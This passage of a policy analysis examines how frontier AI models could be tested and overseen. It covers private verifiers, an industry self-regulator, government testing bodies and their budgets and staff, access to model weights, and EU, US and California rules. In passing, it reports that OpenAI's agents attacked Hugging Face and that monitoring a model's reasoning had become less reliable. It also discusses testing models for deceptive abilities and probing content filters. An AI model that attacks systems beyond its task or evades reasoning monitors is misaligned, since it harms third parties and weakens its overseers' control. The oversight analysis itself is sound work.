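Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a different private body, a mutual insurer owned jointly by frontier companies. It would enforce standards, have companies review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Each company would have a reason to object to another's carelessness because its own money would be at stake. This would be hard to combine with Ball's proposal, because the legal protection Ball proposes would remove many of the claims that make insurance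 worth buying.

### A self-regulator on the model of finance

The model here is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. The industry funds it, but most brokers must join. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an equivalent for AI in July 2026. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the US. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the body could slow the industry if necessary. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic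 and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reports that Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract world-class staff and pay for large-scale testing.

The US government considered creating an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027.

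The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report by 李, says the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should also run tests itself. Some thought the government's testing unit lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, but nobody had decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

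In the filter example, the authority would set the standard, an auditor it had certified might run the test, and the developer would receive the result. It isn't clear who could then stop the release, because the planners have not said what powers the authority would have. FINRA's members are legally bound by its rulings, whereas a member of a voluntary body can leave.

The best argument for self-regulation is that a company that delays a model to fix its filter may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so companies might all accept a common rule that none would follow alone. Mark makes this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum for a self-regulator that a government agency supervises. Each member company would have a seat on the board, and the agency would approve the independent directors. Safety researchers from the companies could join the committees that write the audit rules, and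 industry money would let the self-regulator pay market wages. Mark concedes that the industry might capture the self-regulator, but points out that companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see.

Those seats and payments are also the arrangement's main weakness. A Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding with that of credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board, but even they can gradually adopt the industry's priorities. The article recommends that AI companies not fund the work of defining what "safe" means. Industry could pay for shared testing equipment instead.

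Rivals also worry about exclusion. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models. They would avoid the cost of assessment, but might later have to meet standards written by other companies. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role in AI but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

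In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also agreed with the Trump administration to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and each company will hire its own auditor.

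### The case for private governance

Ball argues that a single government regulator would oversee AI badly, partly for political reasons, though he does not claim that AI is harmless or that companies will look after safety unprompted. AI companies could capture the regulator, and groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, could lobby it to slow AI down or make its products less useful. He thinks elected politicians should settle those conflicts openly. He also asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere assume that regulation must have only one supplier.

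His first practical objection is that governing AI will probably require using AI, for example to write tests and monitor compliance, and government agencies tend to adopt new technology late. Legislatures may also underfund a regulator they support. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, has had backing from both parties but still lacked money and relied on outdated computer systems. A private body could raise money from philanthropists and other private donors.

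Developers could improve safety by sharing what they learn, but competition law makes direct sharing risky, so they need an intermediary. But they may hesitate to trust a government with sensitive information that it could use against them. METR, a private organisation with no power to punish developers, got unusually deep access at Anthropic, which offers some support for this concern.

Fixed pay scales and slow recruitment can keep experts out of public bodies. But Ball observes that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people anyway, so he does not count hiring among the problems unique to government. Private verifiers would have difficulties of their own, because many of the people they need come from AI companies and may still own shares in them. He suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards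 and limiting their proportion of the staff.

Several verifiers could try different methods at once. One might specialise in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and another in companies that build products on other developers' models. A method that worked badly would affect only part of the industry.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law also thinks existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging developers' safeguards (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). But he asks whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional, since American law limits how far a private body can exercise public power.

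Some White House officials put even more trust in the companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported in September that the White House favoured letting the industry police itself. One official said that the companies had the most expertise and understood what the government's voluntary framework required. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, adding that companies could slow down their own models if they were worried about them.

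The White House official is probably right about expertise, since the companies train the models and employ many of the people who know most about them. That is a good reason to make them run tests and explain the results, but it does little to justify letting them decide whether the results are good enough. Toyota's engineers knew more about their throttle than NHTSA did, yet the public still wanted someone else to examine it. The official also complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything", which is a problem for a plan that relies on them to set common rules.

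### Who judges the private verifiers?

The main objection to Ball's scheme is that it still requires the government to judge technical work. His commission has to decide which applicants are competent, audit them periodically and recognise when one has been negligent. If a verifier approves the filter and a chemical attack follows, the commission has to decide whether the verifier missed something a careful tester would have found. Officials who have never tried to break a filter would have to rely on the account of the verifier or one of its competitors.

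Ball partly accepts this. He suggests giving permanent seats on the commission to officials such as the head of what is now CAISSI. His private system would therefore draw on a public technical body and work less well if that body were weak.

The market is also small. If six developers shared three verifiers equally, each verifier would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. A client can threaten to leave as soon as it dislikes a result, whereas the commission may not discover poor work until after an accident. Even then, the commission might hesitate to punish the verifier, because doing so would remove legal protection from its other client, which might have done nothing wrong.

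Checking samples of the verifiers' work would catch some failures earlier. Suppose the verifiers certify 20 models in a year and get two badly wrong. If government researchers retest five at random, the chance that they miss both is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55 per cent. If they retest ten, it falls to 10/20 × 9/19, or 24 per cent. These figures optimistically assume that a retest always exposes the mistake. If each retest took 27 person-weeks, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, ten retests would occupy about six people for a year.

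A regulator would need far more than six people to test everything itself. Private verifiers could save the government a lot of work, as long as it keeps a small team with the skill and access to repeat some of their tests. Without that team, the government couldn't tell whether competition among verifiers was producing better tests or more lenient ones.

### Matching the form to the job

In this table, Sentinel and licensed verifiers are proposals, and the self-regulator is the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

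| Form | Speed | Independence | Access | Cost | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside the enforcer (AI Office) | Short route from finding to order, though casework can delay research | No company funding, but political leaders control it | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models | Public money for staff and computing | Orders and fines, through the Commission |
| Research body without powers (AISI) | Can test as soon as a developer agrees, but nobody has to respond | No company funding, but ministers control it, and it needs developers' goodwill | Voluntary | Public money for staff and computing | None |
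| Measurement and standards unit (CAISSI) | Tests can be quick, while agreed standards take longer | Similar to AISI's | Voluntary | Public money, with partners sharing some work | None, though buyers can act on published results |
| National laboratory (Sentinel) | Years to build | Depends on its director's ties and its legal protection | Pledges, or a legal duty | Highest, with £1 billion a year as the reference point | Advice, unless it becomes a regulator |
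| Expert panel and contracts (EU) | Contractors can start quickly, while panel members work part-time | Strong for the panel, variable for contractors | Through the Commission | Low for the panel, flexible for contracts | None of their own |
| Licensed private verifiers | Fast testing, but only a yearly audit | Developers choose them, while government can revoke their licences | A condition of certification | Companies or donors pay most of it | Can withdraw a certificate and its legal protection |
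| Industry-funded self-regulator | Fast if members agree | Weak, because members pay for it and may help govern it | Members agree to provide it | Industry pays | Undecided, and limited unless a law supports it |

Moving an expert from one type of institution to another does not necessarily make the expert more independent. 李 reports that the companies planning the standards authority had considered Paul Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as scientific advisers, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. Christiano was already on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advising the government's testing unit. The field is small enough that several supposedly separate checks could rely on the same people.

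A government can combine these forms, and the right mix depends on the rule being enforced. Tests that draw on weapons secrets belong in a public body with security clearance. Contractors or licensed verifiers can handle tests that many organisations know how to run. An enforcer that may have to defend a ban in court needs at least a few researchers of its own, whoever does the testing.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would test the models. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, a government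 employee could discover the broken filter and the commerce secretary could stop the release. Under the other two, the regulator would first have to decide whether to believe a private verifier's report. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, the government would rely on voluntary access for some time, because most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

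## Hiring, paying and equipping the staff

To judge whether a private verifier's report is credible, a regulator needs staff with the skills to write one. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues called for closer ties between machine-learning researchers and government, partly to provide such expertise. The number of experts a government needs depends on how often it tests models and which skills it can borrow.

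### Skills to hire and skills to borrow

Testing a model for a single danger takes people from several professions. Machine-learning researchers work out how to get the model's best performance, and evaluation engineers build the software that runs the tests. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that has estimated the cost of the US testing unit's work, evaluators must then read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed.

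Statisticians decide how many attempts a test needs. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 14 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 20 attempts in a row, so 20 failures are weak evidence of safety. Biologists and chemists write the tasks and judge the answers. Security specialists test whether a model can break into computer systems, and they also protect the secrets that developers share. Lawyers negotiate access and, in an enforcement agency, make sure the evidence can withstand a legal challenge.

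Biology is the easiest of these skills to borrow. A weapons expert may be busy for months while a team designs a test, but the team can keep using the test after the expert leaves. The Institute for Progress expects the US unit to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with departments that already employ such experts, including Energy and Homeland Security. Statisticians can also help design a test and then leave. Engineers are harder to borrow because a team needs them again for every new model, and they get better at spotting odd results as they see more models. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's only listed vacancy under chemistry and biology was for a senior software engineer.

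The AI Office has some security expertise and borrows more. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the department that houses the office. Neither fact shows whether the unit could judge a biological test.

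### Staff, money and computing power in 2026

The three governments publish different figures about their testing bodies, and none publishes a complete set. The British numbers come from the AI Security Institute's website and the annual report of its parent department (DSIT, 2026). The European staff numbers come from Virkkunen. The Institute for Progress calculated the American budget from a congressional appropriation and a government loan.

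| Body | Staff | Money | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff (July 2026), with policy and operations staff on top | £66 million a year. The Treasury announced a further £120 million on 24 October 2026. | Priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion |
| CAISSI | No public headcount | About $15 million in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026 | No public figure |
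| AI Office's safety unit | Over 40, out of more than 140 in the whole office (before August 2026) | No public figure for the unit | No public figure |

The £1.5 billion is the value of programmes that AISI shares with other researchers, so it is a poor guide to how much computing AISI uses. The extra £120 million is also hard to interpret because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the number of years it covers. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute in the 2025 settlement. For the AI Office as a whole, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites a think tank's figure of €46.5 million.

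Published counts of the European safety unit's staff differ. Stan put it at 36 people on 28 July 2026, while the New York Times reported about 40 on 27 September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Virkkunen had already given a figure of over 40 before August, so growth over the summer is unlikely to explain the difference. The lower number may leave out some category of staff, though Stan does not explain the difference. "About 40" is the better figure because Virkkunen is the commissioner responsible and was replying to a formal question.

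The unit may be about to grow. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53, some of whom would run a scheme for supervised testing of new products. If all 38 had joined the safety unit by September, the New York Times would have found nearly 80 people there. According to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030. The report also gives the figure of 36 officials.

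Another common claim, from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, is that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The article was published before the latest renaming. The funding comparison is correct. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million. AISI gives some of its money to outside researchers as grants, so the gap in what the two bodies spend on their own work may be smaller.

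The claim about staff is plausible, but confirming it would require an American headcount. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a senior technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for at most 42 of them. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put AISI's total staff at over 150 around the start of 2025, more than three times as many. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports only about 100 employees, but that is probably the number of technical staff.

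### How large is the pay gap?

The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary US federal scale in Washington in 2025. A special grade for senior scientists went up to $225,700 that year. AISI advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, and the top figure is worth about $195,000. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on dangerous abilities, at $555,000 plus shares. The salary alone is 2.8 times the top of AISI's range or the ordinary federal scale, although the job was more senior than most of those at AISI.

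Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Within three months of its founding, AISI had hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about as quickly. But the EU AI Office still had no head of its safety unit after more than 100 days. Transformer found that at least two AI Office staff had moved to AISI in 2025.

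The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays far less than the AI companies, so something besides pay must attract people to it. Its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers influence, including "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. Staff also get to work on models that nobody else outside the developer has seen. But AISI's successful hires give a one-sided picture, because they leave out people who turned down a job over the salary.

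Governments also face obstacles to hiring besides pay. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance that can keep experts without a long history of British residence out of classified discussions. CAISI hires only US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers who already live in America. Political turnover may also deter applicants. In April 2026, the White House removed one CAISI director after four days.

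Higher salaries would currently do little to increase CAISSI's staff. When NIST updated the unit's careers page on 30 September 2026, all six teams were marked as not hiring. AISI listed eight openings in October, but at least four only invited expressions of interest. A government should find out whether it lacks applicants or funded posts before it changes its pay scales.

### Ways round the gap, and what they cost

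**Special pay.** About half of AISI's top package in 2025 was an allowance for technical talent, on top of an ordinary civil-service salary. In the US, the Institute for Progress recommends hiring team leaders on the senior scientific grade or outside the normal civil-service rules. The senior grade raises the pay ceiling by only about $30,000, so it helps recruit people who are already inclined to come. Larger rises reduce the number of staff a budget can cover. If the full cost per person rose by half, CAISSI's $15 million would pay for at most 28 people instead of 42. Colleagues doing similar work on the ordinary scale may also resent the difference.

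A fixed term of two years may attract someone who would never join the civil service for life. The AI Office hired its first technology specialists in 2024 as contract agents, whom the Commission can normally employ for no more than six years. But a regulator that relies on fixed terms has to replace staff constantly. A team of 26 on two-year terms loses 13 people a year, and if each newcomer takes 11 weeks to become useful, the team loses 143 weeks of work a year, or about three full-time jobs.

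Short terms also create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator in the final months of a contract may be testing a future employer's model. Recruits who still own shares in a developer have the same conflict and cannot test that company's models unless they sell. With 26 testers divided among four risk areas, each area has six or seven people. If two of them must step aside whenever OpenAI releases a model, the area loses about 30 per cent of its capacity to test the models those two know best.

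**Secondments.** A seconded expert works for the government while remaining another organisation's employee. American agencies can lend staff to one another, sometimes without charge, and a 1970 law lets them borrow people from universities, non-profit organisations and state and local governments, but not from companies. Britain's DSIT brings in outsiders through an Expert Exchange Programme. Borrowing is quick, but the lender may want its expert back when the government needs them most.

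A secondment from an AI developer would be the hardest to manage, because the developer has an interest in how its own model fares and an even stronger interest in seeing its rivals' unreleased models. The seconded expert could safely teach staff how training works or help build testing software, but should not see another company's confidential results. That restriction rules out most of the work the regulator is short of people for.

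**Fellowships.** CAISSI's Applied Systems team takes part in a National Academies research associateship programme, which takes applications in February and August. Fellows are often early in their careers, so they need supervision from senior staff, who are already scarce. Donor funding also raises questions about the donor's motives. In October 2023 Politico reported that the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing AI fellows in federal agencies and congressional offices with money from Open Philanthropy. Critics objected that the funder had ties to leading AI companies.

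The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST. The Institute for Progress favours it as a way to pay for large fellowship schemes and partnerships, while Congress would still fund the core work. A foundation can spend money faster than an agency and isn't bound by federal pay scales. But a company could help pay for the unit that tests its models. The foundation could reduce this conflict of interest by refusing money from developers whose models are being tested, or by pooling donations and not letting donors choose which people or projects to fund.

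Gifts of equipment raise the same question. In October 2026 the UK Treasury said OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will detect biological threats, so it has no obvious reason to favour either company. A testing body that relied on such credits would be in a weaker position, because a developer unhappy with its findings could decline to renew the credits.

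All these routes draw on the same small pool of experts, and so would the private verifiers that Ball proposes.

### A sizing example

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a public body tests 24 new models a year in four risk areas, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, and each test takes 12 weeks of one person's time:

24 models × 4 risk areas × 12 person-weeks = 1,152 person-weeks

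At 45 working weeks a year, that is about 26 full-time staff who would do nothing but test. The total excludes people researching better tests, engineers who maintain the software, and managers.

| | No automation | Automation saves a quarter of the work | Automation saves half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 releases a year | 26 staff | 19 | 13 |
| 48 releases a year | 51 staff | 38 | 26 |

If releases double, automation that halves the work on each one therefore only keeps the total workload the same. It may also save less time than it first appears to, because people would have to check the results. METR, for example, warned about uncaught errors in its own AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face attack.

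The 12-week figure is the least certain. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, though it was much broader than a test of one danger. If every test took that much work, the body would need 58 people to test 24 releases.

Yearly averages also understate the staff needed in the busiest weeks. If developers gave the 30 days of early access that President Trump's June order encourages, the body would need 12 people to complete the 48 person-weeks of work on one model in about four weeks. Two models arriving together would occupy 24 of the 26 staff, and a third would need ten more people than the body has. It could keep contractors on call, skip some risk areas, or ask developers for more time, which a body without legal powers would get only if they agreed.

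### Paying for it

At $350,000 each, 26 testers would cost about $9 million a year, or three-fifths of CAISSI's $15 million budget. If the number of releases doubled and testing wasn't automated, the cost would rise to about $18 million, more than the whole budget.

The Institute for Progress offers two larger versions of the American unit. One, costing $26 million a year, would run basic tests and write baseline standards, but could do little work with industry or other countries. The other, costing $84 million, would do all the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Its largest item is developing tests and standards, at $24.6 million, followed by running tests and following the field, at $13.7 million. The institute adds 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs for computing power, or about $5.7 million. That would buy roughly 14 times the computing power that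 METR and Redwood used to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The $84 million is probably too low because the institute assumes that finished tests will run for many years before they need major updates, freeing engineers for other work. Most benchmarks have become outdated much faster, and a unit that keeps replacing its tests will have to keep its engineers. The institute also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as the UK does. That figure is too high, because testing a model takes the same amount of work regardless of the country's size.

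The institute wants Congress to increase the unit's direct funding and pass the EPIC Act. If Congress does not act, the administration could move money within NIST's $1.1 billion research account, about 70 per cent of which is flexible, or draw on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. It could also request $84 million for fiscal 2028. Selling tests to other agencies and borrowing their staff would help for a while, but the institute thinks these measures would not pay for even the $26 million version.

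Politicians have so far proposed less. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, though the institute notes that officials had prepared the request before the spring's more capable models came out. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it when Transformer described it. The bill the House Science Committee advanced in June would raise funding to $20 million, the most a House budget rule allowed. In the sizing example, 26 testers and 26 researchers and engineers would need five to nine support staff, at the ratios the Institute for Progress uses. Employing all of them would cost $20 million to $21 million, so the committee's bill would leave nothing for computing power.

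## Getting access to models and company records

Even a well-funded team of testers will learn little about an unreleased model if its developer won't let them use it. How much they can learn depends on what the developer shows them, how long they have, and what the law lets them do if the developer refuses access.

### What each level of access reveals

A tester with an ordinary customer's account can show that a chemical-weapons filter fails by getting past it once, but showing that it holds is much harder. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work, which takes a month at 100 requests a day. The developer may also ban the account, because a tester's requests look like an attacker's. The model is already on sale during this testing, so criminals can look for the same weakness.

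Access before release gives the developer time to fix the filter before the public can exploit it. But testers who use the same interface and filter as customers can learn no more about the model than a customer could. They also must check that they are testing the right version, since a developer may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. An access agreement should therefore identify the version and require the developer to report later changes.

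When a model refuses a request, it may be unable to help, or its developer may have trained it to decline. Testers can tell the difference if the developer gives them a version with reduced safeguards. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. It therefore assumed that the model could have done whatever it declined to do. That assumption makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it can also lead them to overestimate what the model can do. Testing a version with reduced safeguards doesn't show how well the product on sale resists misuse, so testers need both versions.

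Outsiders need internal records and interviews with staff to learn how a developer reached its safety claims, because using the model, in any version, doesn't reveal this. METR's investigators learned why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face by reading transcripts of the agents' reasoning, although they could never query the main model. Records can also reveal tests that a company ran but left out of its public report, and how its staff were using a model before release. Interviews can fill in some of what nobody wrote down, and an employee may mention a record that the investigators didn't know to request.

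A model's weights are the values of its parameters, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Testers who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, examine its internal calculations, and ask it as many questions as they like without the developer seeing them. But the weights don't show which tests the company ran or how its staff use the model, so a regulator with the weights would still want the company's records.

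### The EU's powers

Since 2 August 2026, three articles of the AI Act have let the European Commission demand documents, test models and order changes. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to hand over the technical documentation that the Act makes it keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic showed that written requests are a limited way to check compliance, because the companies wrote the answers themselves.

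The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself in two situations, when the documents are not enough to judge whether the company has complied and when the office is investigating a systemic risk to the EU. Fortune reported that the Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Before testing a model, the office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission's request for access must give reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing.

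The Act refers only to access through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It lets the Commission ask for access to the weights and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. This access can be as deep as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and volume of access, which would help a tester who needs thousands of attempts. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

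Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so the office's ability to act on such risks depends on its ability to test models. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

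A large company that refuses access or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Some companies might prefer to pay the fine if they expected the test to end in a ban. But in urgent cases the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if the company appears at first sight to have broken the rules.

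It is less clear whether the Commission can demand access to a model that nobody outside the company has used. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that this exempts its unreleased model. The Commission could reply that its power to keep a model off the market would be of little use if it could demand access only after launch. Until a court decides, the EU's ability to test models before release may depend partly on companies' consent.

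According to Martino Lena, even officials with full access may not notice the judgements behind a company's results, such as when it decided to stop testing. For example, OpenAI released Astra even though its own report says that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in development where companies have to make such choices, and require them to explain each choice. This would help officials who don't yet know what to ask under Article 91. However, a company can think of a respectable reason for almost any choice, so the explanations would be most useful for comparing companies.

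### Hungary's proposal

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing much earlier access for the EU. A Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts would join developers' work during development and testing. The team would assess risks and could slow or stop work on a model it judged dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. On 1 December Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said that developers' voluntary pledges were not enough.

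The team could see problems that arise before there is a finished model to test, as happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would also learn which records exist, so it could ask for them by name. But placing four experts in each of six companies would take 24 people, more than half the current staff of the AI Office's safety unit. Most of these companies are also in the United States, where EU officials have no authority to enter an office or stop a training run. The EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe, but it would probably need new legislation, because orders under the AI Act concern models on the European market.

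### American agreements and the June order

The US government's testing unit gets access to models through agreements with AI developers, and it signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, when the unit was still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). These agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

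By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers had frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The EU had done much less hands-on testing. But the figure doesn't show how many models developers withheld or how long each evaluation lasted. Outsiders have little chance of finding out, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

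A month later, President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a separate route. Its text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows for a review of up to a month, ending when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get early access to improve their defences against cyberattacks. News reports such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) gave the same maximum but described the review as coming before public release. If the trusted partners had a model for two weeks before the public did, the government could get it up to 44 days before public release. The order sets no minimum for the gap between the two releases or for the length of the review, so a developer could offer a five-day review and still comply.

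The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The review is voluntary, and the order bars using this part of it to create a licensing requirement. Even so, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

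The order also covers less than its press coverage suggested. A model qualifies based on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, which the government measures with a classified test. A model that excelled at chemistry but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI by name, though it gives NIST's director a consulting role.

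The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline. It consists of cybersecurity tests, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) adds in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed how it would score the tests or when companies would start using them. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but that doesn't explain why the public can't know how long reviews last or whether testers get models with reduced safeguards.

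### California's "trust but verify"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and starts with public disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious safety incidents and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state reviews the law's definitions every year.

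The design's name comes from an earlier California policy report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, and it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

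The provisions for checking companies' claims are less developed. An official can compare a company's framework with its release report, its incident notices and what its employees disclose. If the framework promises a test that the report doesn't mention, the official can follow up. But SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 92, so California can't demand the model and run the missing test. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Companies can also remove trade secrets from what they publish, although they must explain the redactions and keep the original text for five years.

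Ziosi and the co-authors agree that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They consider some basic questions unresolved, including which companies the policies should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. Several people involved have since moved to organisations with an interest in the answers. One author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

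### What fits into 30 days

Suppose that 12 testers, three for each of the four risk areas in the earlier sizing example, get a model for the full 30 days. They have both the version meant for sale and one with reduced safeguards. A realistic schedule might look like this:

| Days | Work | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Connect to the model, confirm the version, and check the equipment on an older model whose scores they know | Unsigned confidentiality terms |
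| 3–7 | Run existing automated tests on the version with reduced safeguards | Limits on the number of requests |
| 8–14 | Read transcripts to see why the model failed, give it better tools and instructions, and run the tests again | Too few experts to read the results |
| 15–19 | Try to break the safeguards on the version meant for sale | Safeguards that the developer hasn't finished |
| 20–22 | Repeat surprising results, write up the findings, and let the developer correct factual errors | Disagreement over what a result means |
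| 23–27 | The developer fixes what the testers found | A problem that requires retraining the model |
| 28–30 | Test the fixes | A fix that creates a new weakness |

The second week is the easiest to cut and probably the most valuable, because that is when testers discover that a model failed for lack of a tool rather than ability. The 14-day limit that some in industry wanted would have ended the review before anyone attacked the safeguards or wrote up the results.

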